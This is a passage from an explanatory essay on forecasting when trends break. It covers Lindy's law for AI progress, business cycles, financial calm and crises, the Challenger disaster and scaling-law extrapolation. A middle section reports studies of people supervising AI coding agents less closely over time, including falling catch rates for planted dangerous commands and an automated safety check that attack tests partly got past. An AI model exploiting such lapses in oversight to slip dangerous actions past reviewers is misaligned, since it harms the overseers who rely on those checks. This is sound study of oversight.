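The chance that the next k years are calm too is (1 − h)ᵏ for each value of h. Averaging over all values, weighted by the density above, gives (n + 1) / (n + k + 1). The chance of at least one break in the next k years is what remains:

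k / (n + k + 1)

After seven years without a break, the chance of one in the next two years is 2 / (7 + 2 + 1), or 20%. The chance of a break in the next year alone falls from 50% with no data to 11% after seven calm years and 4.5% after twenty. A long record is therefore a real reason for reassurance here, even though the regime itself has not changed.

With only seven observations, the starting assumption has a large effect on these numbers. Before any data, it implies an even chance that the regime ends within a year, which is too pessimistic for most trends that people choose to chart. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on hazards near 0 and near 1, gives 11% for the next two years instead of 20%.

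With more history, both the starting assumption and the latest run of calm matter less. By 1990, eight postwar US expansions had ended after a total of 357 months, a rate of 2.2% a month, according to the dates in *Further Evidence on Business-Cycle Duration Dependence* (Diebold, Rudebusch and Sichel, 1993). A ninth expansion had lasted 90 months. Including it lowers the rate only to 1.8%, because the earlier endings already show that expansions end. Hamilton's survey gives a general version of this calculation, which adds prior counts to the number of times the economy has left a state and the number of times it has stayed. With a prior count of one for each and no exits so far, the result is Laplace's rule.

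### Lindy's law and the trend in AI

A similar rule has become popular in arguments about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander replies to people who expect AI progress to flatten out soon because every exponential curve eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. He agrees that growth must eventually slow, but says this is no reason to expect it to slow now. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend should use Lindy's law, which says that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He counts about seven years of rapid AI progress and expects about seven more, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

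Alexander explains the idea with geysers. If a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor who saw it erupt within the next hour would have arrived extraordinarily late in its cycle. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is likely. This reasoning assumes that the visitor arrives at a random moment in the life of the process. The chance that a process of age t ends within a further time k is then k / (t + k). For the second geyser, the chance of an eruption within the hour is 60 / 70, or 86%. For AI, where t is seven years, the chance of a change within two years is 2 / 9, or 22%.

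This is close to the 20% from Laplace's rule, and the difference comes from the unit of time. If we count 84 calm months instead of seven calm years, Laplace's rule puts the chance of a break in the next 24 months at 24 / 109, which is also 22%. The two formulas converge as the periods get shorter. Using Lindy's law in this form therefore amounts to assuming that the hazard is constant and unknown, with very little prior information about its size.

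Lindy's law is loosely worded, and the chance of a break depends on how it is read. Under the distribution that gives 22%, seven more years is the median, so the trend is as likely to end before then as after. The average is infinite, because the chance of lasting k more years falls so slowly that very long runs dominate the average. Another Pareto distribution does have an average of seven more years. Under that one, the chance of lasting k more years is the square of 7 / (7 + k), so the chance of a change within two years is 40% and the median is only 2.9 years. Taking "on average" literally therefore means expecting a break much sooner than Alexander's figure implies.

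A more serious objection is that the answer depends on the start date chosen. Alexander mentions two: 2019, for the so-called scaling era, and 2017, for OpenAI's early language model GPT-1, which actually came out in 2018. Another possible start is April 2024, when the best models' rate of improvement nearly doubled on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. If that was a break, the present regime is only about 2.6 years old.

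| Start of the present regime | Age in years | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, the scaling era | 7 | 22% |
| April 2024, the change in slope | 2.6 | 43% |

The start date of a trend depends on how the trend is defined. "AI has been improving dramatically" remains true if progress halves or doubles in speed, so a trend defined that way has lasted a long time, through many changes. "The best models gain about the same number of points each year" is a stricter description, and a trend that fits it will have started more recently. A forecaster should therefore decide which kind of change matters before counting the years. Otherwise it is easy to look at the chart and pick the start date that gives the preferred answer.

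The assumption that we observe the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People ask how long a trend will last when it has become famous or seems to be faltering, and these moments may come late in its life. The 22% from Lindy's law covers any change in the trend, including a speed-up, so the chance of the slowdown that Alexander's opponents expect would be lower.

Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for people who have no model of what drives the trend. He supports it with a list of forecasts that wrongly predicted a flattening, such as yearly projections of solar power deployment. He chose them because they failed, so they can't show how often such predictions are wrong. His example of the airspeed record supports predictions of a flattening, because the record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. His argument works well against someone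 who says that AI progress must stop soon but can't say why. It is weak as a forecast, because a reasonable change of start date can double the answer.

### A hazard that rises with age

The discussion so far has assumed a constant hazard. Many things become more likely to fail as they age, and economists have long wondered whether expansions do too. Their term for a link between hazard and age is duration dependence, which is positive if the hazard rises as the regime ages and negative if it falls. *A Nonparametric Investigation of Duration Dependence in the American Business Cycle* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1990) tested the hypothesis that age makes no difference and found some evidence against it for whole cycles, measured from one peak or trough to the next.

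Diebold and Rudebusch then worked with Daniel Sichel to estimate how the monthly hazard changes as an expansion ages. In US expansions before the Second World War, it rose from about 3% to 25% after fifty months. The hazard rose similarly in French, German and British expansions of the same era. In US expansions after the war, it rose only from 2% to 3% over eight years, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change.

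In a comment published with the chapter by Diebold and colleagues, Bruce Hansen warned that the researchers had chosen the war as the dividing line between the two periods after looking at the data. Even a series with no break has stretches that look unusual, so someone who picks the dividing line to fit those stretches will find breaks too often. Hansen ran tests that allow for this and still found that the behaviour of expansions had changed. But the most likely date for the change was 1969, which doesn't fit an explanation based on the war.

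Studies that infer the state of the economy from growth figures also disagree about expansions. Durland and McCurdy (1993), in *Duration Dependent Transitions in a Markov Model of U.S. GNP Growth*, extended Hamilton's filter so that the chance of leaving a state depends on how long it has lasted. They found that recessions become more likely to end as they age, but found no such effect in expansions. Lam (1997), in *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence*, also let average growth vary with age, and found that older expansions grow more slowly but are less likely to end. If Lam is right, a long expansion is reassuring both because it suggests that its chance of ending was low to begin with and because that chance falls as the expansion continues.

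The main obstacle is the small number of expansions. Berge and Pfajfar (2019), in *Duration dependence, monetary policy asymmetries, and the business cycle*, first estimated the effect of age from national data. Taken at face value, their estimate implies that the hazard of a 170-month expansion is about twice that of a 42-month one, but the uncertainty was so large that they could not reject a flat hazard. The economists' saying that "economic expansions do not die of old age" partly reflects how few old expansions there have been to study.

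To get more cases, Berge and Pfajfar studied individual US states, which had 247 completed expansions between 1976 and 2015. A state expansion had a 3.3% chance of turning into a recession at 42 months old and about a 4.5% chance at 170 months. The effect of age was clear but modest, and interest rates were much more informative. The expansions are not fully independent, because the states share a national economy, so they provide less evidence than 247 independent expansions would.

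Nobody has a comparable set of AI regimes. Hamilton advises against estimating a complicated rule for entering and leaving recessions from only eleven post-war recessions, and AI forecasters have fewer breaks than that to work with. To judge whether a break becomes more likely as an AI calm continues, they therefore have to rely mainly on arguments about causes, such as people taking more risk when nothing goes wrong.

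### Learning and ageing together

We are likely to be unsure both how large the hazard is and whether it rises. Suppose we start by considering two possibilities equally likely. In one, the hazard is constant at 2% a year. In the other, it is 0.5% in the first year and rises by 0.5 percentage points each year, reaching 10% in year 20. The chance of a break in the first year is the average of 2% and 0.5%, or about 1.3%.

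Suppose that 20 years pass without a break. The chance of this was 66.8% with the constant hazard and 33.7% with the rising hazard (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.985 and so on down to 0.90). The calm was thus about twice as likely with the constant hazard, so the probability of the rising hazard falls from 50% to 33.7 / (33.7 + 66.8), or about 34%.

If the hazard is rising, it has reached 10.5% for year 21. The chance of a break in that year is then 0.34 × 10.5% + 0.66 × 2%, or about 4.9%. That chance has nearly quadrupled, even though the years without a break have made a rising hazard less likely.

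| Years without a break | Probability that the hazard is rising | Chance of a break in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 51% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 48% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 34% | 4.9% |
| 30 | 14% | 3.8% |
| 40 | 3% | 2.5% |

As the calm continues, a break looks more likely for the first two decades and less likely after that. In the first few years the calm is slight evidence for a rising hazard over a constant one, because the rising hazard starts below 2%. Between years 5 and 20 the calm is increasingly strong evidence against a rising hazard, but the hazard rises faster than our belief in it falls. After year 20 our belief falls faster than the hazard rises. A regime with a steadily rising hazard would very probably have ended by year 40, so a calm that long is strong evidence that the hazard was constant all along.

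The numbers are invented, and other starting beliefs would give different results. Someone who began with only a 10% probability of a rising hazard would put the chance of a break in the next year at 1.9% at first and 2.5% after 20 calm years. The increase is much smaller, but even this person has no reason to be more relaxed than at the start.

### Which hypotheses a record can separate

Each of these results follows from the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule. A record favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. When we know the hazard, we have only one hypothesis, so the record can't change our estimate. When the hazard is constant but unknown, the calm favours low values over high ones because it is more likely under low values.

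Some hypotheses predict the same record up to today and differ only afterwards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hazard is 2% a year for twenty years and then jumps to 20%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 2%. Both hypotheses give twenty calm years a probability of 67%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the calm years don't change the odds between them. The chance of a break in year 21 is therefore 3.8%, and a longer calm record before the jump would not have lowered it. Russell's chicken was in this position, since it would have been fed every day whether or not the farmer planned to kill it.

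A well-known example from currency markets is what economists call the peso problem. For more than twenty years, Mexico kept its currency fixed at 12.5 pesos to the dollar. Yet in the early 1970s, peso deposits kept paying higher interest than dollar deposits, and the forward rate (the price agreed today for exchanging currencies at a later date) implied that the peso would fall. It did not fall, so these forecasts were repeatedly wrong in the same direction. In August 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it lost more than a third of its value in dollars.

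Correct forecasts could have produced such a record. Suppose the peso had a 6% chance each year of losing half its value. The expected loss would be 3% a year, so a fair forward rate would be about 3% below the official rate. In every year without a devaluation, this forecast would be about 3% too low. The chance of twenty such years in a row is 0.94^20, or 29%. An observer who looked only at those twenty years could easily conclude that investors were irrationally pessimistic about the peso.

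Maurice Obstfeld's *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* develops this idea into a formal model in which investors make no systematic mistakes, yet their errors look predictable and the forward rate can even point in the wrong direction. The paper also discusses other explanations of such errors, including speculative bubbles and the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. The peso problem is therefore a possible defence of a forecaster with a poor record, but it is easy to misuse, because a forecaster can excuse almost any excess of caution by citing a disaster that has not happened yet.

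The likelihood ratio measures how strong such a defence is. Twenty years without a devaluation had a 29% chance of happening if the yearly risk was 6%, and was certain if there was no risk. The record therefore favours "no risk" by about 3.4 to 1. This is some evidence against the gloomy investors, but not enough to dismiss a 6% risk that seemed likely for other reasons.

The same thing can happen to a careful AI forecaster. Suppose that the best models gain 15 points a year on some scale, and the forecaster sees a 10% chance each year that the gain drops to 5. The forecaster therefore expects an average gain of 14 points, which is one point too low in every year that the trend holds. After seven such years, a critic can point to seven errors in the same direction and recommend dropping the allowance for a slowdown. But if the 10% was right, seven years without a slowdown had a 48% chance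 of happening, so the run favours the critic's view by only about two to one.

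## Can a calm period make a break more likely?

A regime can become more likely to break as it ages because of how people respond to calm. If they borrow more or check less because nothing has gone wrong, they can raise the chance of a break or the damage from one. Economists have a theory of this effect, a formal model and some historical data. Psychologists have found something similar in experiments, and researchers have recently begun to measure it among people who use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running commands and editing files).

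### Minsky's instability hypothesis

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that long prosperity makes a financial system fragile. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers by how much of their debt payments they can meet from income. Hedge borrowers can pay the interest and repay the loan. Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but need a new loan when the old one falls due. Ponzi borrowers can't even pay the interest, so they have to borrow more or sell assets.

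Suppose a landlord earns $10,000 a year and the interest rate is 5%. With a debt of $80,000, the interest is $4,000 a year, which leaves enough to repay some of the loan each year. With a debt of $180,000, the interest is $9,000, which leaves too little to repay the loan on time. If the interest rate then rises to 6%, the interest on the larger debt is $10,800, which is more than the landlord earns, so the landlord becomes a Ponzi borrower without having borrowed any more.

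Minsky's first theorem is that an economy is stable under some ways of financing and unstable under others. His second is that prolonged prosperity moves the economy from stable financing to unstable financing, as speculative and Ponzi borrowers owe a growing share of the debt. If the central bank then raises interest rates to fight inflation, borrowers who are short of cash all try to sell assets, and prices may collapse. Such a crisis needs no large outside shock. But Minsky did not prove the theorems in this paper, and he did not say how long the calm must last or how much debt is too much.

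### The volatility paradox

Calm can lead to more borrowing even if nobody becomes careless, because many financial firms set their risk limits from recent volatility. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, and its rule is that a price fall of two standard deviations may cost it at most 20% of that. If volatility is 4% a year, such a fall is 8%, so the fund may hold $250 million of assets, $150 million of it borrowed. If measured volatility drops to 2%, the same rule allows $500 million. Now suppose prices fall by 10% and measured volatility returns to 4%:

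| | Volatility was 4% before the fall | Volatility was 2% before the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Assets held before the fall | $250m | $500m |
| Loss | $25m | $50m |
| Fund's own money afterwards | $75m | $50m |
| Assets the rule now allows | $187.5m | $125m |
| Assets the fund must sell | $37.5m | $325m |

After the calm, the same fall in prices causes twice the loss and nearly nine times the forced sales. If many funds follow similar rules, their sales push prices down further and force more selling.

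The example assumes that a 10% fall is as likely after the calm as before. If shocks of every size had halved, the fund would face the same risk as before, because its larger holdings would offset the smaller shocks. The fund is worse off only if ordinary fluctuations shrink while rare shocks stay large, and the small forecast errors in the years before 2008 were not enough to rule that out.

Brunnermeier and Sannikov, in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, built a complete model of such an economy. It has "experts", who use capital productively and finance it partly with debt, and households, who use it less productively. When experts lose money they sell capital to households, the price falls, and the experts lose more. The model separates the risk of outside shocks from the risk that these price movements add. When outside risk is lower, experts pay out more of their profits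 and keep a thinner cushion against losses. The model's results for four levels of outside risk are:

| Outside risk | Highest added risk | Share of time when households hold some capital | Share of time when they hold more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.64% | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 6.69% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 6.51% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 6.33% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

When outside risk falls by a factor of 100 in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, the added risk at the worst moments hardly changes. They call this the volatility paradox. The model implies that crises remain possible even when outside risk is very low, and that below a certain point, lowering it further makes the economy almost no safer. It does not imply that low outside risk makes the economy more dangerous overall, because the economy then spends far less time in trouble.

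Everyone in this model anticipates shocks correctly, unlike the complacent investors Potter blamed for the depth of the 2008 recession. The table also compares economies with permanently different levels of outside risk, so it does not show whether danger builds up during a calm spell in one economy. Testing that requires historical data.

### Two centuries of stock-market volatility

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, collected up to 211 years of stock prices from each of 60 countries, ending in 2010. Their sample has 3,700 country-years and 259 banking crises. They needed a long history because a typical developed country has a banking crisis only about once in 37 years.

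They measured each year's volatility as the standard deviation of twelve monthly stock returns, adjusted for inflation. They also estimated a slow-moving trend for each country, using only data from that year and earlier, to represent the volatility that investors had come to expect. They then split volatility into a part above the trend and a part below it:

high volatility = volatility − trend, if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

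low volatility = volatility − trend, if this is negative, and 0 otherwise

Finally, they tested whether the averages of these measures over the previous five years predicted the start of a banking crisis, controlling for income, inflation, government debt and the quality of political institutions.

Once the controls were included, low volatility predicted crises but the level of volatility did not. Volatility 1% below trend over the five years raised the probability of a crisis by 1.01%. If both figures are percentage points, as is usual for such estimates, a typical country's risk would rise from 2.7% a year to about 3.7%. The effect was smaller when the averages covered one year (0.64%), two years (0.68%) or ten years (0.84%). Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people need a few years of calm to change their expectations and build up debts, but after a very long calm, low volatility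 seems normal and no longer encourages extra risk.

By their calculation, low volatility as a warning signal would rank a randomly chosen crisis year as riskier than a randomly chosen quiet year 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A signal of roughly this quality might flag 70% of crisis years and 30% of quiet years. With one crisis every 37 years, only about 6% of the flagged years would be crisis years. Such calm would therefore roughly double the probability of a crisis but still leave it unlikely in any one year.

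The study also tested two ways calm could lead to a crisis. In data on 37 countries since the 1960s, low volatility was followed by unusually high lending to households and businesses, with 1% more calm going with 0.73% more excess credit. In data on 31 countries since the 1980s, low volatility was followed by higher leverage, the ratio of financial firms' assets to their own capital, with 1% more calm going with a 0.63% increase. Leverage rose even after allowing for the growth in lending, which suggests banks were not simply making more loans.

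Banking crises often hit many countries at once, so the 259 crises are not independent. When Danielsson and colleagues grouped them into 48 episodes, volatility in the five years before an episode was still significantly below trend on average. They found no significant relationship in 1800–1913, which they attribute to the small role of stock markets at the time. They also found none in a sample of 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, which had few crises.

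The evidence that crises follow calm periods is stronger than the evidence that calm is worse than turbulence. The estimate for high volatility was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of low volatility. In an earlier draft of *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2016) reported that both unusually high and unusually low volatility predicted crises.

It is also uncertain whether the calm causes the crises. In *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises*, a column for a general audience, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) write that the data support a causal chain from calm to lending to crisis. But the regressions show only that the events tend to come in that order. A lending boom could keep markets calm for a time, since borrowers in difficulty can easily get new loans.

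The study also does not show that steady economic growth leads to crises. It measures how calm share prices were relative to each country's own trend. Average stock volatility in the sample was highest during the Great Moderation, when output was unusually stable.

### Near misses and the Challenger launches

People can also take more risk after a calm period that was partly due to luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or narrowly escaped failure partly by chance (a near miss). Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one whose mission had failed.

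In further experiments, the researchers gave all participants data on the chance of failure but told only some of them about earlier near misses. In one experiment, according to the supplement by Dillon and Tinsley, the two groups' information differed by one paragraph. Participants who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If they had not, asking people for that estimate may not reveal that they have become more willing to take risks.

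In a later paper, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people underestimated danger when they saw near misses as disasters that did not occur, but became more careful when they saw them as disasters that almost happened. Schneier (2015) quotes the paper in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

The space shuttle Challenger is the best-known case outside the laboratory. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members, because hot gas leaked past the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers found damage to the seals as early as the second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for such damage, but the engineers concluded from their analysis that the joint still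 had a margin of safety, and they approved further flights. As more shuttles returned safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers came to accept more damage as normal.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most of those involved followed the rules and did not think they were gambling. The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. There had been no accidents up to then, but inspections of the same flights had shown repeated damage. Anyone using a safe record as evidence should therefore ask how close the successes came to failure.

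### Checking AI agents less with experience

A similar feedback in AI would require people to relax their supervision of AI systems as a good record builds up, and there is now some direct evidence that they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked by default for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause.

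Part of this change may come from users discovering a setting they would have liked from the start. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the tool, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed the same 400 reviewers over seven months, which avoided the problem of users leaving. The reviewers made 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 28% in their earliest reviews to 42% in their latest, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the same period. The reviewers who became most lenient also tended to cut their comments most.

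This looks like declining scrutiny, but the agents were updated during those months, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence against better code as the explanation. They could not rule it out because they had no direct measure of code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of code review, also found signs of habituation in reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their comments. Approval rates changed steadily, with no sudden shift to alert a team that its checks had weakened.

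Researchers can measure scrutiny directly in an experiment because they know which actions are dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Because this decline happened within one session, it may reflect tiredness more than trust in a good record. The testers also knew that none of their own work was at stake.

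The experiment also suggests that this kind of complacency can do only limited harm. When the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, the share of dangerous commands that got through rose from 83% to 95%, an increase of about one-seventh. People who already catch so little can't make things much worse by paying less attention. Giving an agent access to more important systems could increase the damage from a mistake far more.

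*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after allowing for how often and how long they had used agents. If the feedback worked mainly through a lack of bad news, the developers who had heard of incidents should have been more careful. The survey can't show what caused the difference. An incident that did no harm to the developer may work like a near miss, but heavy users may also hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, in ways that the survey did not capture.

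Evidence about companies is weaker than evidence about individual users. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default for many customers so that an automated check, rather than the user, now reviews most actions. This greatly reduced human approval, but the company justified it with experiments and attack tests, not with months without trouble. Some companies probably widen permissions because nothing has gone wrong, but no published study seems to have measured how common this is.

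### Skill, better-targeted review and repairs

Fewer manual approvals do not necessarily mean worse supervision. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Users also seem to choose where to focus. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is partly a sensible use of time, because a bad plan can spoil hours of work, while most requests are for harmless commands.

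People with more relevant knowledge also recover more often when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and used a model to rate each person's expertise in the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success in 15% and novices in 4%. Novices gave up in 19% of these sessions, and everyone else in 5–7%. But the ratings measure knowledge of the subject, such as accounting, and a person can use an agent for months without gaining any of that knowledge.

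Developers can also use experience to repair the system. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. The testing company Apollo Research then attacked the check, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. People learned from looking for failures, and would have learned little from a quiet month about which attacks the check would miss.

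Automation can also weaken the skills that people need when it fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. After clinics introduced AI to help detect growths, detection declined in examinations done without it. The decline would not appear in the results of AI-assisted examinations, which could stay good as long as the AI worked.

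### How far the comparison with leverage holds

Human skill resembles the cushion of capital in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model. It takes time and money to maintain, it seems unnecessary while all goes well, and people need it most when the automatic system fails. Giving an agent more access similarly resembles taking on more financial exposure. A mistake that does little damage when an agent can only edit a test file can be serious when the agent controls a company's live database. If people extend access because the agent has done well on easy tasks, its record is weak evidence of how much harm it could now do.

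Wu and colleagues found some support for this concern. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less review, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions less carefully than others did for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Many organisations may also rely on the same model, so one fault could affect them all together, much as a fall in prices affects every fund that holds the same assets.

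The comparison is weaker in other respects. A fund's limit rises by formula when measured volatility falls, while most organisations have no formula that links an agent's permissions to its record. AI agents can also become more reliable. If an agent's error rate halves while the share of its actions that nobody checks doubles, the number of unchecked errors stays the same. Permissions can also be more selective than borrowing usually is. A company can let an agent make easily reversed changes and still require approval for payments or deletions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public platform appeared irreversible.

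Investment funds and companies that use AI agents differ most in what happens after something goes wrong. A fund that loses money may have to sell, and its sales harm other funds. A company that finds a fault in an agent can usually restrict or stop it, which tends to contain the damage, and the developer can correct the fault for every customer at once. Stopping is harder if the company no longer has staff who can do the work without the agent. A small failure could then force the company to choose between continuing with a faulty system and halting the work, which is closer to the position of a borrower who can't repay.

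These arguments mostly concern a jump in harm, but Minsky's theory could apply directly to a slowdown in AI progress. Years of steady gains may encourage developers and their suppliers to borrow for data centres that pay off only if the gains continue. A modest slowdown could then leave some of them unable to refinance their debts, and the resulting cuts in investment would slow progress further.

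## How far do accurate scaling-law fits carry beyond the data?

Developers pay for ever larger training runs partly because scaling laws have predicted the results of such runs well. A close fit to small models is good evidence about somewhat larger models trained the same way. It is much weaker evidence about far larger models, about which tasks a model will be able to do, and about new training methods.

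### The formula and a worked example

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's error at this task is its loss. It is the logarithmic score from Sempere's example, averaged over tokens, so a lower loss means that the model gave higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed what has become the standard formula for it:

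L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because even an ideal predictor could not predict every word of a text. A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

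Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants from more than 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published chart and estimated the constants again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Take a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training data, both within the range of the experiments. N^0.3478 is about 3,006, so the size term is 482.01 / 3,006, or 0.160. The data term works out at 0.153, and adding the floor gives a loss of 2.131. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so multiplying both N and D by 7 requires 49 times as much computing power, or compute:

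| Parameters | Tokens | Relative compute | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 49 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 4,900 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

The model in the last row is more than 40 times as large as the largest in the experiments. The original constants, which came from largely the same runs, give losses of 2.106, 1.921 and 1.806 for the three rows. The two versions of the formula differ by 0.025 within the range of the data and by 0.080 in the last row. The latter gap is larger than the 0.069 between the corrected prediction and its floor.

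The comparison somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because the original estimates were faulty. The software that searched for the best constants stopped too early, which also made the error bands far too narrow. The original paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that links the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

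### A successful prediction and a costly mistake

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a simpler formula, with a floor and a single power of compute, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate. The small models had used the same training methods as GPT-4, and OpenAI had designed its systems to behave predictably at different scales. This is one result that the company chose to publish, so it shows that such a long extrapolation can work but not how often it does.

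A scaling law that fitted well led developers to allocate their compute badly. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found power laws for loss, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively little data. Their results implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers then built GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion, and trained both on about 300 billion tokens.

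Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times as much compute calls for roughly three times as much of each. To test this, they used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On average, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early because the same compute was better divided between model size and data.

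The 2020 fit had looked good partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues measured short training runs. Developers usually make large adjustments to a model early in training and smaller ones towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues planned all their runs for the same length and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through, when adjustments were still large. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues think this made training on less data look less effective than it was, and contributed to the wrong advice.

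The small size of the models also mattered. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) simulated training runs from Chinchilla's formula, but used the 2020 study's small model sizes and its parameter count, which left out embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). By the paper's formula, embeddings make up half of all parameters in a model with about 10 million others, but only about 3% in a model with 1.6 billion. The simulated data gave almost the same exponent as the 2020 study, close to 0.73, although Chinchilla's formula implies about 0.5 for large models. A researcher with only those small models could have fitted the data closely and still given the wrong advice for large ones.

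The Chinchilla result may itself need correcting at larger scales. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than their power law implies, and they had only two comparable large training runs.

### Errors inside and outside the data

Researchers can measure how far a scaling law extends by fitting it to small training runs and predicting larger, held-out ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, did this with the original Chinchilla data. The formula described the full dataset well. They then fitted it only to runs that used less compute and tested it on the larger ones, which used up to 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. Its predictions became worse, and more so as the gap widened. Their own model, a simplified simulation of training, made better predictions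 across gaps of up to 1,000 times. The largest models in those tests had only about 2 billion parameters.

*Skaling* (2026) compares errors inside and outside the fitted range. In four tests, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 95% to 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its errors far outside the data were about three to seven times as large as those inside. The overall fit was therefore a poor guide to the size of extrapolation errors.

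Data can also cover a wide range of model sizes but too few ratios of training tokens to parameters. If every model in an experiment has 20 tokens per parameter, researchers can't easily separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training data, because the two always grow together. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests formulas fitted to such data on models with other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation and Kaplan's formula explained 50%.

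Nobody can derive from theory the scale at which a scaling law should stop holding, because there is no accepted explanation for the law. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), the reason loss follows a power law at all "remains unclear".

### Broken scaling laws

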